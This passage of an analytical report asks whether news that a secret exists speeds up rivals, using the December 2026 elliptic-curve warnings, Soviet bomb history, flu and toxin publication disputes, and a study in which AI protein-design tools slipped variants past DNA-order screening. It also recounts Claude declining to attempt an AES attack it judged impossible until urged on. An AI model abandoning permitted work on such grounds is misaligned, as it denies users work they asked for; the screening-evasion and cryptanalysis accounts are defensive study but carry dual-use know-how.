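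The two groups would differ in more than the listing. Project Zero and ZDI concentrate on serious flaws in important products, which attackers also favour, so the study would have to match flaws by product and severity. It would also have to compare rates per day of exposure, because some flaws stay unfixed much longer than others. Among Project Zero's listed flaws, the makers of the font library FreeType fixed several within a day or so of the report, while Google took about 200 days to fix three in BigWave, a video component of its Pixel phones. The count should stop at the 90-day deadline, when the team's policy is to publish the whole report, because any later attack could have drawn on that report.

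Researchers can also count only the attacks that somebody notices. Trend Micro has filters to detect attacks on the flaws ZDI lists, but nobody has a filter for an unlisted flaw known only to its finder and the software's maker. Even if attackers exploited both kinds equally often, the listed flaws would appear to be exploited more.

Counting only attacks on listed flaws could also understate the harm, because the list may draw an attacker to Apple's image-handling code, where they find a flaw that isn't listed. The study should therefore count attacks on the whole component, before and after it first appeared on the list.

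If attackers exploit 1% of unlisted flaws before the fix, and listing doubles that to 2%, the study would need about 2,300 flaws in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Project Zero's list for 2026 has only 107 flaws, which is far too few. Even if nobody had attacked any of them, the true rate could be nearly 3%. ZDI's list could supply enough flaws in a year or two.

Project Zero could avoid much of the matching by comparing its flaws from before and after the trial began in July 2025. By then it had logged 2,131 flaws with 90-day deadlines, nearly all without an early notice, and the same team chose them under much the same rules as the later ones. But AI tools made rediscovery more common over the same period, so a rise in attacks after the trial began would not be enough to show that the list caused it. A better test would be to list only a random half of new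 reports. Phone makers would lose half of their early alerts, but Project Zero would find out whether attackers were using the alerts that remained.

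## What did outsiders infer from the encryption warnings of December 2026?

The encryption warnings of December 2026 were a surprise because they concerned mathematics that specialists had trusted for decades. No official or company behind the warnings said which algorithms were weak, but within two days many specialists had settled on the same guess.

### From rumour to official warning

The rumours began in late November. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, recalls vague posts saying that encryption was broken, followed by claims that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography had been broken. Tangermann (2026), in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, describes days of speculation about an AI algorithm that could crack systems like RSA.

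On 30 November, Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the newest encryption standards. The news added to the confusion, though the result was of little use to an attacker. The computer scientist Steve Bellovin wrote in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that exploiting it would take a quantum computer noticeably larger than the universe.

The same day, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that might break cryptography. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes the topics he warned about, which included integer factorisation (which RSA depends on), discrete logarithms (elliptic curves) and lattice problems (the new standards). The list was so broad that it gave outsiders hardly any idea where to look.

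The first official warning came on 2 December, when the NSA (2026) told operators of the US government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. One reason it gave was that AI companies had privately disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting some cryptography in use. The NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director added in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026).

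The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards in the United States, followed on 3 December, saying it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urging organisations to adopt them faster (NIST, 2026). Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST named no algorithms. NIST also seems to have been referring to Anthropic's lattice papers when it expressed confidence, not to the private disclosures.

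On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the government had been referring to their discoveries, and said these had nothing to do with the lattice papers. They withheld their methods and exact discovery timelines, which makes it hard to tell whether one company's success influenced the other's.

### What "bits of security" means

Elliptic-curve cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line and lets people sign messages so that anyone can check who sent them. An elliptic curve, for this purpose, is an enormous collection of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. The owner of a key picks a secret whole number, adds a published point that everyone shares to itself that many times, and publishes the result. A computer can do this in a fraction of a second even if the secret number is more than 70 digits long. Nobody has published a practical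 way to recover the secret number from the result.

The curves P-256 and Curve25519, which protect a large share of web connections, use numbers of about 256 bits, and the larger curve P-384 uses 384-bit numbers.

As Cook explains, cryptographers say such a system has 128 bits of security if breaking it takes as much computation as breaking AES with a 128-bit key. Each extra bit doubles the work. They believed that a 256-bit curve gave 128 bits of security, and Cook estimates that a brute-force attack at that level would take enough energy to boil all the water on Earth. Losing one bit would hardly matter at that scale, but losing 43 would cut the work by a factor of nearly nine trillion.

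This is why cryptographers can call a system "broken" when nobody can yet break into it in practice. They mean that it is less secure than its users thought.

### How the field narrowed

Outsiders could rule out a lot from the official statements alone. The statements said that NIST's post-quantum standards were safe. The advice to adopt them suggested that the weaknesses were in the public-key systems they replace, chiefly RSA and elliptic curves, rather than in ciphers such as AES, which they don't replace. Anthropic and OpenAI then said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, so there was no point in looking for programming errors. People needed all this information to decide what to replace, but attackers could also use it to narrow their search.

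Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said on 2 December that his company had been briefed. According to Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, he advised people to "assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" was affected. Shostack (2026) notes in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* that he soon backed off and told them to follow the NSA's guidelines instead.

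Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, looked for clues in those guidelines. The NSA's technical advisory told operators to list the algorithms they use and to check particularly for any not approved under its existing rules. Its examples of unapproved algorithms included every elliptic curve except P-384 and the larger P-521, but not RSA. The advisory accepted 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 for certain keys that are hard to replace. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum attack would be a serious threat only if quantum computers had also improved greatly, and the agencies mentioned no such progress.

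Ryan Hurst, an engineer who has worked on such migrations, was less confident about what to infer from the same list. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), he replied that the NSA's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would expect to see those choices whether or not anyone had found a new attack. int08h relays a similar objection from the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who pointed out that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its approved list a decade earlier.

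Hurst is right that the NSA's disapproval of 256-bit curves predated 2026 and so can't show what happened that year. But the NSA also continued to approve RSA and P-384, and it would hardly have kept recommending RSA as a stopgap if somebody had found a practical way to factorise large numbers. Bellovin made this point in SMBlog and inferred that AI systems had made no progress on factoring. The agencies had said that something in current use was affected. Since the large curves and long RSA keys were apparently sound, the 256-bit curves were the most widely used candidates left.

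Valsorda's conclusion therefore has more support than the list alone provides, but it's far from certain. The NSA might have kept recommending a weakened system because nothing better was available in time, or the weakness might be in something less common that few people were discussing.

Valsorda noticed that the NSA's advisory allowed a "hybrid" of Curve25519 and a post-quantum method, against all the agency's previous recommendations. That suggests the agency was in a hurry, but it doesn't show which algorithm worried it. Hurst thought the NSA might have hurried only because it expected AI to turn up surprises and knew how long the government takes to replace anything.

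A stronger hint came from Google. According to int08h, the security team for its Chrome browser announced on 3 December that, from 15 March 2027, Chrome would stop trusting P-256 keys held by certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' identities. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Google had also been talking privately to the NSA about AI and encryption. The Chrome team may have known what the weakness was, or may only have read the same advisory as everyone else. Either way, website owners needed to know which keys to replace, and anyone looking for the weakness could read the same announcement.

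Also on 3 December, Bruce Schneier added a note to a blog post saying that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, in the cryptographers' sense. Schneier didn't know the details. Two days later, Cook had heard speculation that a new algorithm reduced the security of an elliptic curve from half its key length to a third, and that RSA was unaffected. If so, a 256-bit curve would have about 85 bits of security instead of 128.

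Cook estimates that, if the rumour is true, the energy for an attack might cost around $100 million, though his rough calculations range from $10 million to $1 billion. Governments could afford that for a few very valuable targets, but ordinary criminals could not. VandeHei reported that the AI companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. His report is consistent with a weakness of roughly this size, but also with many others.

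These accounts may not be independent. Valsorda published his interpretation on Wednesday, Schneier had heard from his source by Thursday, and Schneier remarked that the tip matched cryptographers' hunches. If the source was only repeating Valsorda's interpretation, the tip added no evidence.

| Claim | Status by 5 December | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Stated | The US agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI |
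| NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected | Stated | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| The attack needs no quantum computer | Inferred | Valsorda |
| 256-bit curves are the weak ones | Inferred, and disputed | Valsorda; Hurst was unconvinced |
| AI has made no progress on factoring | Inferred | SMBlog |
| P-256 is "broken" | Rumoured | Schneier's unnamed source |
| A 256-bit curve has about 85 bits of security | Rumoured | Cook, repeating speculation |

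Some people also speculated that the NSA had known about the attack for a decade. If the rumoured formula is right, P-384 would still have 128 bits of security, the level people had expected of P-256, and the NSA has recommended P-384 for years. Hurst and Kobeissi cite the same long-standing preference as a reason to think the advisory contained no news. The preference alone doesn't settle which reading is right, because an agency that wants to keep secrets for 75 years has good reason to choose a larger curve even if it knows of no attack.

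Narrowing the search from RSA and elliptic curves to elliptic curves alone gave someone looking for the weakness one bit of information, if both seemed equally likely, and made the search at most twice as fast. The news that anything had been broken at all was more informative, giving 6.6 bits to a specialist who had put the chance of such a weakness at 1%. A mathematician could also use the rumoured figure of 85 bits to decide how large an improvement to aim for, but if the figure is wrong, it could lead people to look for something that doesn't exist.

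### Did OpenAI know that Anthropic had succeeded?

A second company may have found the weakness before the public heard about it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) reported on 8 December that Anthropic found it in October and OpenAI reproduced much of the result in November. The article gives no source for either date. Its headline names elliptic curves, but the text says nobody has identified the affected algorithm.

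*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, lends the October date some support. According to its unnamed sources, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google paused their AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's nearly stopped in November. A discovery in October would explain why Anthropic stopped first. But according to VandeHei, the companies had been discussing encryption with the government since the summer, so the NSA could have had other reasons to ask for a pause.

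If the dates are right, OpenAI's find could be an independent rediscovery, or it could have resulted from hearing that Anthropic had succeeded. The joint statement says that researchers at the two companies "separately found" weaknesses. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (VandeHei and Johnson, 2026) changes this to "independently", which is a stronger claim because two teams can work separately even if one knows that the other has succeeded. Bernstein and Lange, for instance, wrote their own attack on Infineon's keys but stressed that it wasn't independent work.

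If OpenAI had heard nothing about Anthropic's discovery, it found the weakness independently within two months. Any other company with a comparable model would then probably find it soon too, and the December warnings could speed that up only slightly. If OpenAI had heard only that Anthropic had found something, this would be the best example so far of a discovery prompted only by news of someone else's, and none of the famous software cases is an example of that. If somebody had mentioned elliptic curves, OpenAI would have had a hint, as most of the successful outsiders in those cases did.

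The NSA could have unintentionally alerted OpenAI, since a sudden request to stop cryptography research suggests that somebody has found something worth protecting. But Reuters doesn't say when OpenAI received the request, so it may have come only after OpenAI made its own discovery.

The short gap between the two discoveries doesn't show whether word of the first led to the second. The NSA was already urging people to adopt elliptic curves in 2005. If discoveries of this weakness arrived at a steady rate of one every 21 years, the chance of a second within a month of the first would be about 0.4%, so something must have raised the rate. Word of Anthropic's success could have done so, but so could better AI models at both companies, without a leak. Both companies made their discoveries while testing unreleased models. The Linux kernel's maintainers were already getting duplicate reports from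 people with similar AI tools who didn't need to hear from each other.

### What Anthropic had already published in July

OpenAI also had public evidence that such a search might work. In July, Anthropic had shown that an AI model could find mathematical weaknesses in ciphers, and had published the cost of the work.

Anthropic's model, Claude Mythos Preview, found the attack on the HAWK signature scheme in about 60 hours, after HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The attack cut the estimated work of breaking the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. The other attack, on a version of AES with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling, was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. Anthropic put the cost of each result at roughly $100,000, and neither of the two researchers involved was an expert in the relevant cryptography.

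Those figures are valuable to a rival deciding whether to try something similar. In the search model, they raise the estimate of r, the rate at which a team finds a bypass, and show that c, the cost of searching, is small for a large company. OpenAI may therefore have benefited from an announcement even if it knew nothing about October. But it was testing its own models' cryptographic abilities before release, and might have done so without Anthropic's example.

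Anthropic could safely publish both July attacks in full, because HAWK was only a candidate for a future standard and nobody relies on AES with three rounds missing. It gave HAWK's designers the attack in June and published it in July. The lattice papers in November were a harder case, because they dealt with the mathematics behind standards that people had begun to use. Anthropic shared them with outside cryptographers and the government, then published them too because the results had no practical consequences. Anthropic seems to withhold a method when an attack might become practical against something people depend on. In July it had called for discussion of what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world effects.

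The July account also offers a little evidence about how believing an attack is possible affects the search for one. At first Claude wouldn't work on AES because it thought an improvement was impossible. It wrote that there was "nothing easy to find" in the most-studied cipher of its kind. A researcher then wrote that the models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try", and Claude reorganised the search around new ideas. Over the next few days the researcher sent a handful more messages, mostly urging Claude to aim higher and not to switch to another cipher. Claude found the central idea of the attack three days later.

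Ellis described a similar attitude among cryptographers before his proof. But besides changing Claude's expectations, the researcher's messages asked for original work and kept Claude on the same target. Anthropic doesn't describe a comparison run without those messages.

If an announcement helps mainly by encouraging attackers, those using AI hardly need one, because anyone can tell a model that a cipher has a weakness, whether or not it's true. A credible announcement may matter mostly to the person who has to spend $100,000 on the search, because that person is harder to fool.

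### What would show that the warnings sped anyone up

Even a small speed-up could do harm, because replacing encryption takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI aim to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Britain's cybersecurity agency, after reading the NSA's advisory, kept its target of 1 January 2031 for the most important migration work. Replacing encryption also can't protect messages that spies have already recorded, which they can read once an attack becomes practical.

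On 4 December, two days after the first official warning, int08h knew of no public paper explaining what was wrong with P-256. A paper would be unlikely that soon even if the warnings help attackers a great deal. A government that found the weakness would also be unlikely to publish it.

If an outsider publishes an attack, the date alone won't show whether the warning prompted it. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese AI models are only 90 days behind American ones. On that estimate, if an American model could find the weakness in October, a Chinese one might be able to find it by January, with or without a warning. The evidence that the warning helped would be stronger if someone found the weakness with a model that had been available for months, and their dated notes or prompts showed that they started after 2 December because of the news.

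AI companies could use their records to count how many people asked their models to attack elliptic curves before and after the warnings, and compare the change with that for other hard mathematical problems. A rise only for elliptic curves would show that the warnings had led more people to try, but not that any of them were getting closer to succeeding. The count would miss anyone running a model on their own computers, including most of the governments that could afford to use the attack.

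The July results would let researchers run a direct experiment without searching for a weakness in a system people rely on. They could take a capable model whose training data ended before Anthropic published the HAWK attack, cut it off from the internet and ask it to analyse HAWK many times. In half the runs, they would also tell it that a serious weakness exists. At Anthropic's cost of $100,000 a run, twenty runs would cost about $2 million. If the model succeeded more often or sooner when told about the weakness, that would be good evidence that merely knowing a weakness exists helps an AI model search a cipher for it. The experiment would not account for people whom an announcement persuades to start searching.

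## Did knowing it was possible speed up rivals in weapons research and biology?

In the late 1940s, many American scientists argued that the atomic bomb's only real secret was that it worked, and that the bombing of Hiroshima had revealed this to everyone. If they were right, the Soviet bomb of 1949 is the most serious known case of a rival succeeding because it knew success was possible.

The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that these scientists were resisting calls for more secrecy, so it suited them to say that secrets mattered little. Some sympathisers tried to prove it. In *A tale of openness and secrecy*, Wellerstein (2012) describes nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who had worked on radar during the war, not on the bomb. In autumn 1945 they tried to work out the bomb's technical details from unclassified material. They strayed into classified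 territory, according to *Scientific secrets?*, a blog post that quotes the article at length. But they did this on paper and didn't have to produce any of the material a bomb needs.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, saw secrecy differently. By Wellerstein's account, officials like Groves expected secrecy to make the bomb slower and more expensive for another country to build, but not to prevent it forever, because so much of the work lay in industrial know-how. Both sides could be right in the search model, since news that a bomb works raises p to 1, while secrecy about everything else keeps r low and c high.

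### The Soviet atomic bomb

Soviet physicists were interested in a bomb well before the Americans had one. They began calculating the conditions for a nuclear chain reaction in 1939 and stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941.

One of them, Georgii Flerov, wanted to start again. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb for The New York Review of Books in 1995, recounts how Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped carrying new papers on nuclear physics. Flerov concluded, correctly, that the Americans had a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet one. He could tell from the missing papers that the Americans thought a bomb was worth attempting, but not that one would work, which a bare announcement would have shown.

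Peierls doubted that the letter made much difference by itself, because Moscow already had better evidence. In July 1941 a committee of British physicists had reported that a bomb was feasible and might take two or three years. Churchill decided to go ahead because of the report, and Roosevelt approved further work after a briefing on it. A Soviet agent sent the report to Moscow in October 1941, but nobody there acted on it for almost a year. Holloway gives two reasons for the delay in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). The German army was approaching Moscow, so a weapon three years away was of little use, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the British had planted the report. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942, after intelligence about German work had arrived by another route.

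The Soviet bomb project was still small in early 1945, with perhaps a thousand people or fewer. In May its leaders asked for 400 more. By June they had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos and a Soviet spy. Agents also reported that the Americans would test a bomb in July.

About two weeks before Hiroshima, President Truman told Stalin at the Potsdam conference that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force, but did not say what it was. This was very close to a bare announcement. According to three Soviet memoirs, Stalin talked afterwards about speeding up the Soviet project, but he did not sign the decree that made it a crash programme until 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, many of them mining uranium.

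Fuchs's description of the bomb arrived before Hiroshima and did not lead to a crash programme, so the huge increase in effort probably came from the bombing. The bombing showed Stalin that a bomb would work, but it was also more destructive than he had expected and proved that the Americans were willing to use it. According to Holloway, Stalin feared that they would exploit their monopoly to dictate the post-war settlement. In the model's terms, V rose as well as p, and may have risen more. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, had read the British report in 1942 and concluded then that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought, but Stalin and Beria, who controlled the money, still needed convincing.

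Before long, the Soviet scientists had more to work with than the knowledge that a bomb was possible. On 12 August, six days after Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official history of the project. Shapin (2021) says in *Loose Talk* that the report described how the Americans had organised the work and the basic techniques for making the nuclear material, with a few bare facts about how they assembled the weapon. Officials had judged that this information was common knowledge among specialists, would soon come out anyway, or was inessential to a rival. Soviet scientists soon had a Russian translation and read it avidly. The report left things out on purpose, as Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* explains, but it showed readers which general approaches had worked.

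The spies supplied details that the Soviet team could not yet have found on its own. Fuchs reported a property of plutonium that made a bomb harder to design, before Soviet physicists had any plutonium to measure. Yulii Khariton, who ran the weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American design because they were under pressure to finish quickly. Kurchatov couldn't tell most of his staff where his information came from, and he acquired a reputation for remarkable scientific intuition.

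The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after its crash programme began. Peierls observes that the Manhattan Project had taken about as long, although Soviet scientists had "the advantage of knowing that the bomb would work", as well as the spies and the Smyth Report. But they were working in a country that the war had devastated. Nobody can say how much each advantage contributed. Wellerstein thinks even the time saved by spying is hard to estimate, because the Soviet team distrusted the stolen information and redid the work.

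Uranium shortages and reactor problems, rather than a lack of information, may have held the Soviets up. In August 1945 they did not know where they would get enough uranium, and they found the largest deposits, in eastern Germany, only in 1946. Problems with the first plutonium-producing reactor closed it for a year. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb by 1947. Knowing that a bomb was possible could persuade Stalin to pay for mines and reactors, but it couldn't speed up the mining.

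News of Hiroshima turned the attention of German physicists captured by the Allies to the right question within hours, without help from spies or a published history. The British were holding them in a country house with hidden microphones when the BBC reported the bombing. At six o'clock Werner Heisenberg, their leading theorist, thought the report was a mistake. By the nine o'clock bulletin the group believed it and began to discuss how much nuclear material such a bomb would need, which Heisenberg was still very unclear about. They had no laboratory in which to pursue the question, and historians dispute how much Heisenberg had already understood and chosen not to use.

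### What the first hydrogen bomb gave away

In January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off a much larger explosion. Nobody yet knew how to build one, as Wellerstein and Geist (2017) point out in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*. Soviet physicists had recommended a similar programme the previous summer, but Beria had done nothing about it. Within about a month of Truman's announcement, Stalin had signed two decrees to go ahead.

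Truman's announcement gave no evidence that a hydrogen bomb was possible, so it can't have spurred the Soviet Union by proving that one could be built. Beria told Stalin that the enemy looked likely to have a powerful new weapon and that the Soviet Union needed one too. Governments compete with each other in a way that most criminals don't, and an announcement can start a race between them even when nobody has succeeded.

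The Soviet programme also came close to testing whether hints help. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an account of American thinking about the hydrogen bomb as it had stood in 1946. Soviet leaders set up two groups and gave the account to only one. Andrei Sakharov, who was in the other group, came up with the design that the Soviet Union tested in August 1953. The American idea turned out to be a dead end. Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos during the war, wrote in 1952 that if the Soviets had followed it, "we can only be happy". The case shows that a detailed hint from inside a rival's laboratory can be worse than none, but with only two groups, and Sakharov in one of them, the result may reflect his ability more than the effect of the hint.

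Historians and weapons scientists still disagree about the next step. On 1 November 1952 the United States tested a far more powerful design in an explosion code-named Mike. The Soviet Union tested its own version three years later. Hirsch and Mathews (1990) argued in *The H-Bomb* that fallout from Mike may have given away the central idea, because a skilled laboratory could deduce from the debris something about what had happened inside the bomb.

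Bethe supported Hirsch and Mathews. He had written in 1952 that the Americans reached their design through "a series of accidents", and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the Soviets took a similar course. He agreed when Hirsch and Mathews asked whether three years was about the time the Soviets would have needed to analyse the fallout and build a bomb. Before the American test, the presidential adviser Vannevar Bush had urged a delay, partly because the Soviets might learn from it. Hirsch and Mathews also found a somewhat similar case, in which British scientists learned the key to the design from the debris of the Soviet test in 1955.

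Fallout can reveal a design, but that doesn't prove it did so in 1952. Carson Mark, who succeeded Bethe at Los Alamos, doubted it, according to Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed*. Soviet documents that have come out since then are better evidence, and they count against the theory. Holloway says they show that Soviet officials weren't even sure Mike had been a thermonuclear test. If the Soviet project's leaders had taken the idea from American debris, they would have known that the Americans had thought of it. But in November 1955, just before testing their own version, they wrote that they didn't know whether the Americans had thought of the same principle. They guessed from the size of the American explosions that the Americans probably had.

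A later test may still have encouraged the Soviet designers. The Harvard historian Mark Kramer suggested that fallout from an enormous American explosion on 1 March 1954 might have helped, according to the Harvard Gazette's *How'd the Russians get the H-bomb?* (2009). Holloway also says that the 1954 tests seem to have prompted the Soviet breakthrough, but that nobody worked out the design from the debris. However, Wellerstein and Geist trace the idea to a Soviet memo from January 1954. The March test came too late to inspire that memo, but it could have given the designers a reason to pursue the idea.

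At the Harvard discussion, the physicist Richard Wilson wondered whether knowing that the other side had the answer had been enough to spur the Soviets on, and Holloway agreed. This is the strongest support from a historian of the Soviet programme for the idea that merely knowing the bomb existed had an effect, but it is only a judgement about motives. Bethe thought that the calculations of 1950 would have led nearly every scientist to abandon the hydrogen bomb, and a team in that position has the most to gain from hearing that somebody succeeded. But Sakharov's group already had its own working design by 1953 and was trying to make it more powerful, so it had plenty of reason to continue without that news.

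### Two results from biology

Biologists have sometimes announced a dangerous result but withheld the method. By 2011, two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that, unlike the wild virus, it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. The online timeline *H5N1* records widely read press reports of Fouchier's result in November 2011, before either group had published its paper.

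In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, called for the journals to leave out the details. It feared that terrorists might use them or that the virus might escape from a laboratory. According to SEJ's *US Biosecurity Board Revises Stance on Mutant-Flu Studies* (2012), which quotes a report in Nature, the board also feared that the details would draw more laboratories into the work and so make an accident more likely. This concern was about how many people would search, but the board expected the increase to come from publishing the details, not from the news, which was already out.

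The journals agreed in principle and held the papers back while officials looked for a way to share the details with selected researchers. In February 2012 a World Health Organization panel favoured full publication. At the end of March the board reversed itself. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision. Kawaoka thought the board now better understood what the work meant for public health, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) reported that the board still wanted some of what Fouchier had told it kept out of the paper.

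Kawaoka's paper came out in May 2012 and Fouchier's in June. For more than five months before the first paper, anyone could know that such a virus was possible without having either group's full method. This period is a poor test of whether the news led others to repeat the work, because leading flu laboratories agreed in January 2012 to pause such experiments. But two laboratories had obtained similar results before the public heard about either, so the second did not need public news of the first.

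The other case concerned botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism. In 2013 researchers in California reported that bacteria from an infant patient made a type of the toxin that seemed to be new, and that the standard antitoxins did not neutralise it in their tests. According to Scientific American, they published the discovery but withheld the toxin's genetic sequence, which the journal planned to add once somebody had made an antitoxin.

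Withholding the sequence hindered defenders. KRCU (2014), a public radio station, reported that nobody could independently confirm the claim or consider how to protect the public if it was right. When other scientists obtained the strain, they found that the toxin was a natural hybrid of two known ones and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. According to CIDRAP, officials then thought the sequence less risky to release. As with the CUPS printing flaw, the announcement had made the danger sound worse than it was, but here scientists took more than a year to find that out.

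An attacker would have gained very little from the announcement, because someone who heard about the toxin had neither the bacteria nor the sequence and could not have obtained them by searching longer. By contrast, a programmer who hears that PHP has a flaw can download PHP and start looking for it.

### DNA orders that slipped through

The closest match in biology to a failed software safeguard is more recent. Companies that make DNA to order screen each request for sequences that could produce something dangerous. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI protein design tools could defeat that screening. The tools can propose variants of a known protein with an altered sequence, and screening software that looks for similarity to known dangers may not recognise them.

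The team used open-source AI to generate more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and submitted them to four screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*. The team did all of this on computers. Microsoft's *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* says that thousands of the variants went undetected.

Wittmann and colleagues worked privately with the companies to improve the software, and published in October 2025, only after the companies had deployed the updates. GlobalSpec reported that in a second trial the updated systems caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. The two results can't be compared directly, because "thousands" refers to all the variants and 97% only to the most dangerous ones. The team also kept the most sensitive data and code out of the paper. Researchers who want them have to apply to IBBIS, a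 biosecurity organisation, which checks their identity and their reasons for asking.

This announcement disclosed much more than the fact that a safeguard had failed. It named the safeguard and the kind of tool that defeated it, and revealed that a few sequences still get through. An attacker would learn little from hearing that design tools might defeat screening, because the tools were already public and the idea is fairly obvious to a specialist. The remaining 3% is more of a worry, but the announcement did not identify those sequences, and no one knows whether the proteins would work because the team has only computer predictions.

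Weapons and biology also have a physical barrier that software lacks. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a companion paper, calls DNA synthesis a "key choke point" because it turns a digital design into a physical thing. Somebody who gets an order past the screening still needs a laboratory and the skill to use it, whereas the hard part of breaking into a website is over once the attacker gets past the login. The barrier was higher still for the atomic bomb, which only a handful of governments could afford to attempt. News of a success can do little for people who lack the means to act on it. The history of weapons and biology may therefore understate how much an announcement would help attackers who need only a computer, and it includes too few rivals to measure the effect even where there was one.

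The screening companies could measure this if they keep old orders. They could run the updated software on orders from before and after October 2025 and count those that only the new version flags. A rise would not prove that attackers had read the paper, because honest researchers are also using protein-design tools more. But the companies know who their customers are, so they could check whether the extra orders came from established laboratories or unfamiliar buyers.

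## Can a failure be proved without giving the method away?

People who report a flaw but withhold the method are asking others to take their word for it, and some won't. When Anthropic said in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, Tom's Hardware objected in the headline of *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* that the claim relied on only 198 manual reviews. *Cheesecloth* (2023), a paper on proving that flaws exist, begins with the dilemma that finders face, since telling the public may harm users but telling only the software's maker lets the maker ignore the problem.

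Someone who finds a failure can use several techniques to back up the claim while keeping the method private. These techniques differ in how much they prove and how much they reveal.

### Publishing a fingerprint

The easiest way is a hash commitment, in which the finder publishes a document's fingerprint, computed with a hash function. Suppose the researcher who got past the router's login writes a page describing the method on 1 March, runs it through SHA-3, a current hash function, and posts the resulting string of 56 characters. Nobody can work out the page from the string. In June, once the maker has released a fix, the researcher publishes the page. Anyone can then run it through SHA-3 and get the same 56 characters. This shows that the researcher had exactly that page in March, because changing even one comma would have produced a different string.

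This works only with a secure hash function. With MD5, someone could prepare two pages with the same fingerprint and decide later which to show. The page must also be hard to guess. If it contained only the sentence "The router mishandles very long passwords", an attacker could fingerprint likely sentences until one matched. Adding a long random number to the page prevents this.

Until the researcher publishes the page, the fingerprint proves nothing about the router, because the page could say anything. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) acknowledged that the files behind the fingerprints they published for Anthropic that April "could be empty". They used fingerprints because more than 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unfixed, and they promised to publish each document no later than 135 days after reporting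 the flaw. The promise gives readers some reason to believe the claim, since breaking it would be embarrassing, but it is little help to someone who has to decide this week whether to switch off a server.

The text around the fingerprint can reveal something about the method, even though the fingerprint itself doesn't. One of the April flaws was in a virtual machine monitor, software that makes one computer behave like several separate ones. Carlini and colleagues didn't name the product, but they said that it was in production use, that its language normally prevents memory errors, and that the flaw was in one of the operations where that protection doesn't apply. Few products fit this description. In Rust, one of the languages they mention, programmers mark such operations with the word "unsafe", so an attacker could list them all with a text search.

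Anthropic's later practice reveals less than Project Zero's list, which names the product from the start. Anthropic's public ledger (Anthropic, 2026) had 7,349 fingerprints on 2 November 2026. Before Anthropic tells a project's maintainers about a flaw, the entry shows only the fingerprint and a date. The severity rating appears once Anthropic has sent the report, and the project's name and the type of flaw appear when the embargo ends. Until then, an attacker can learn from the ledger that some open-source project has a severe flaw, but not which project.

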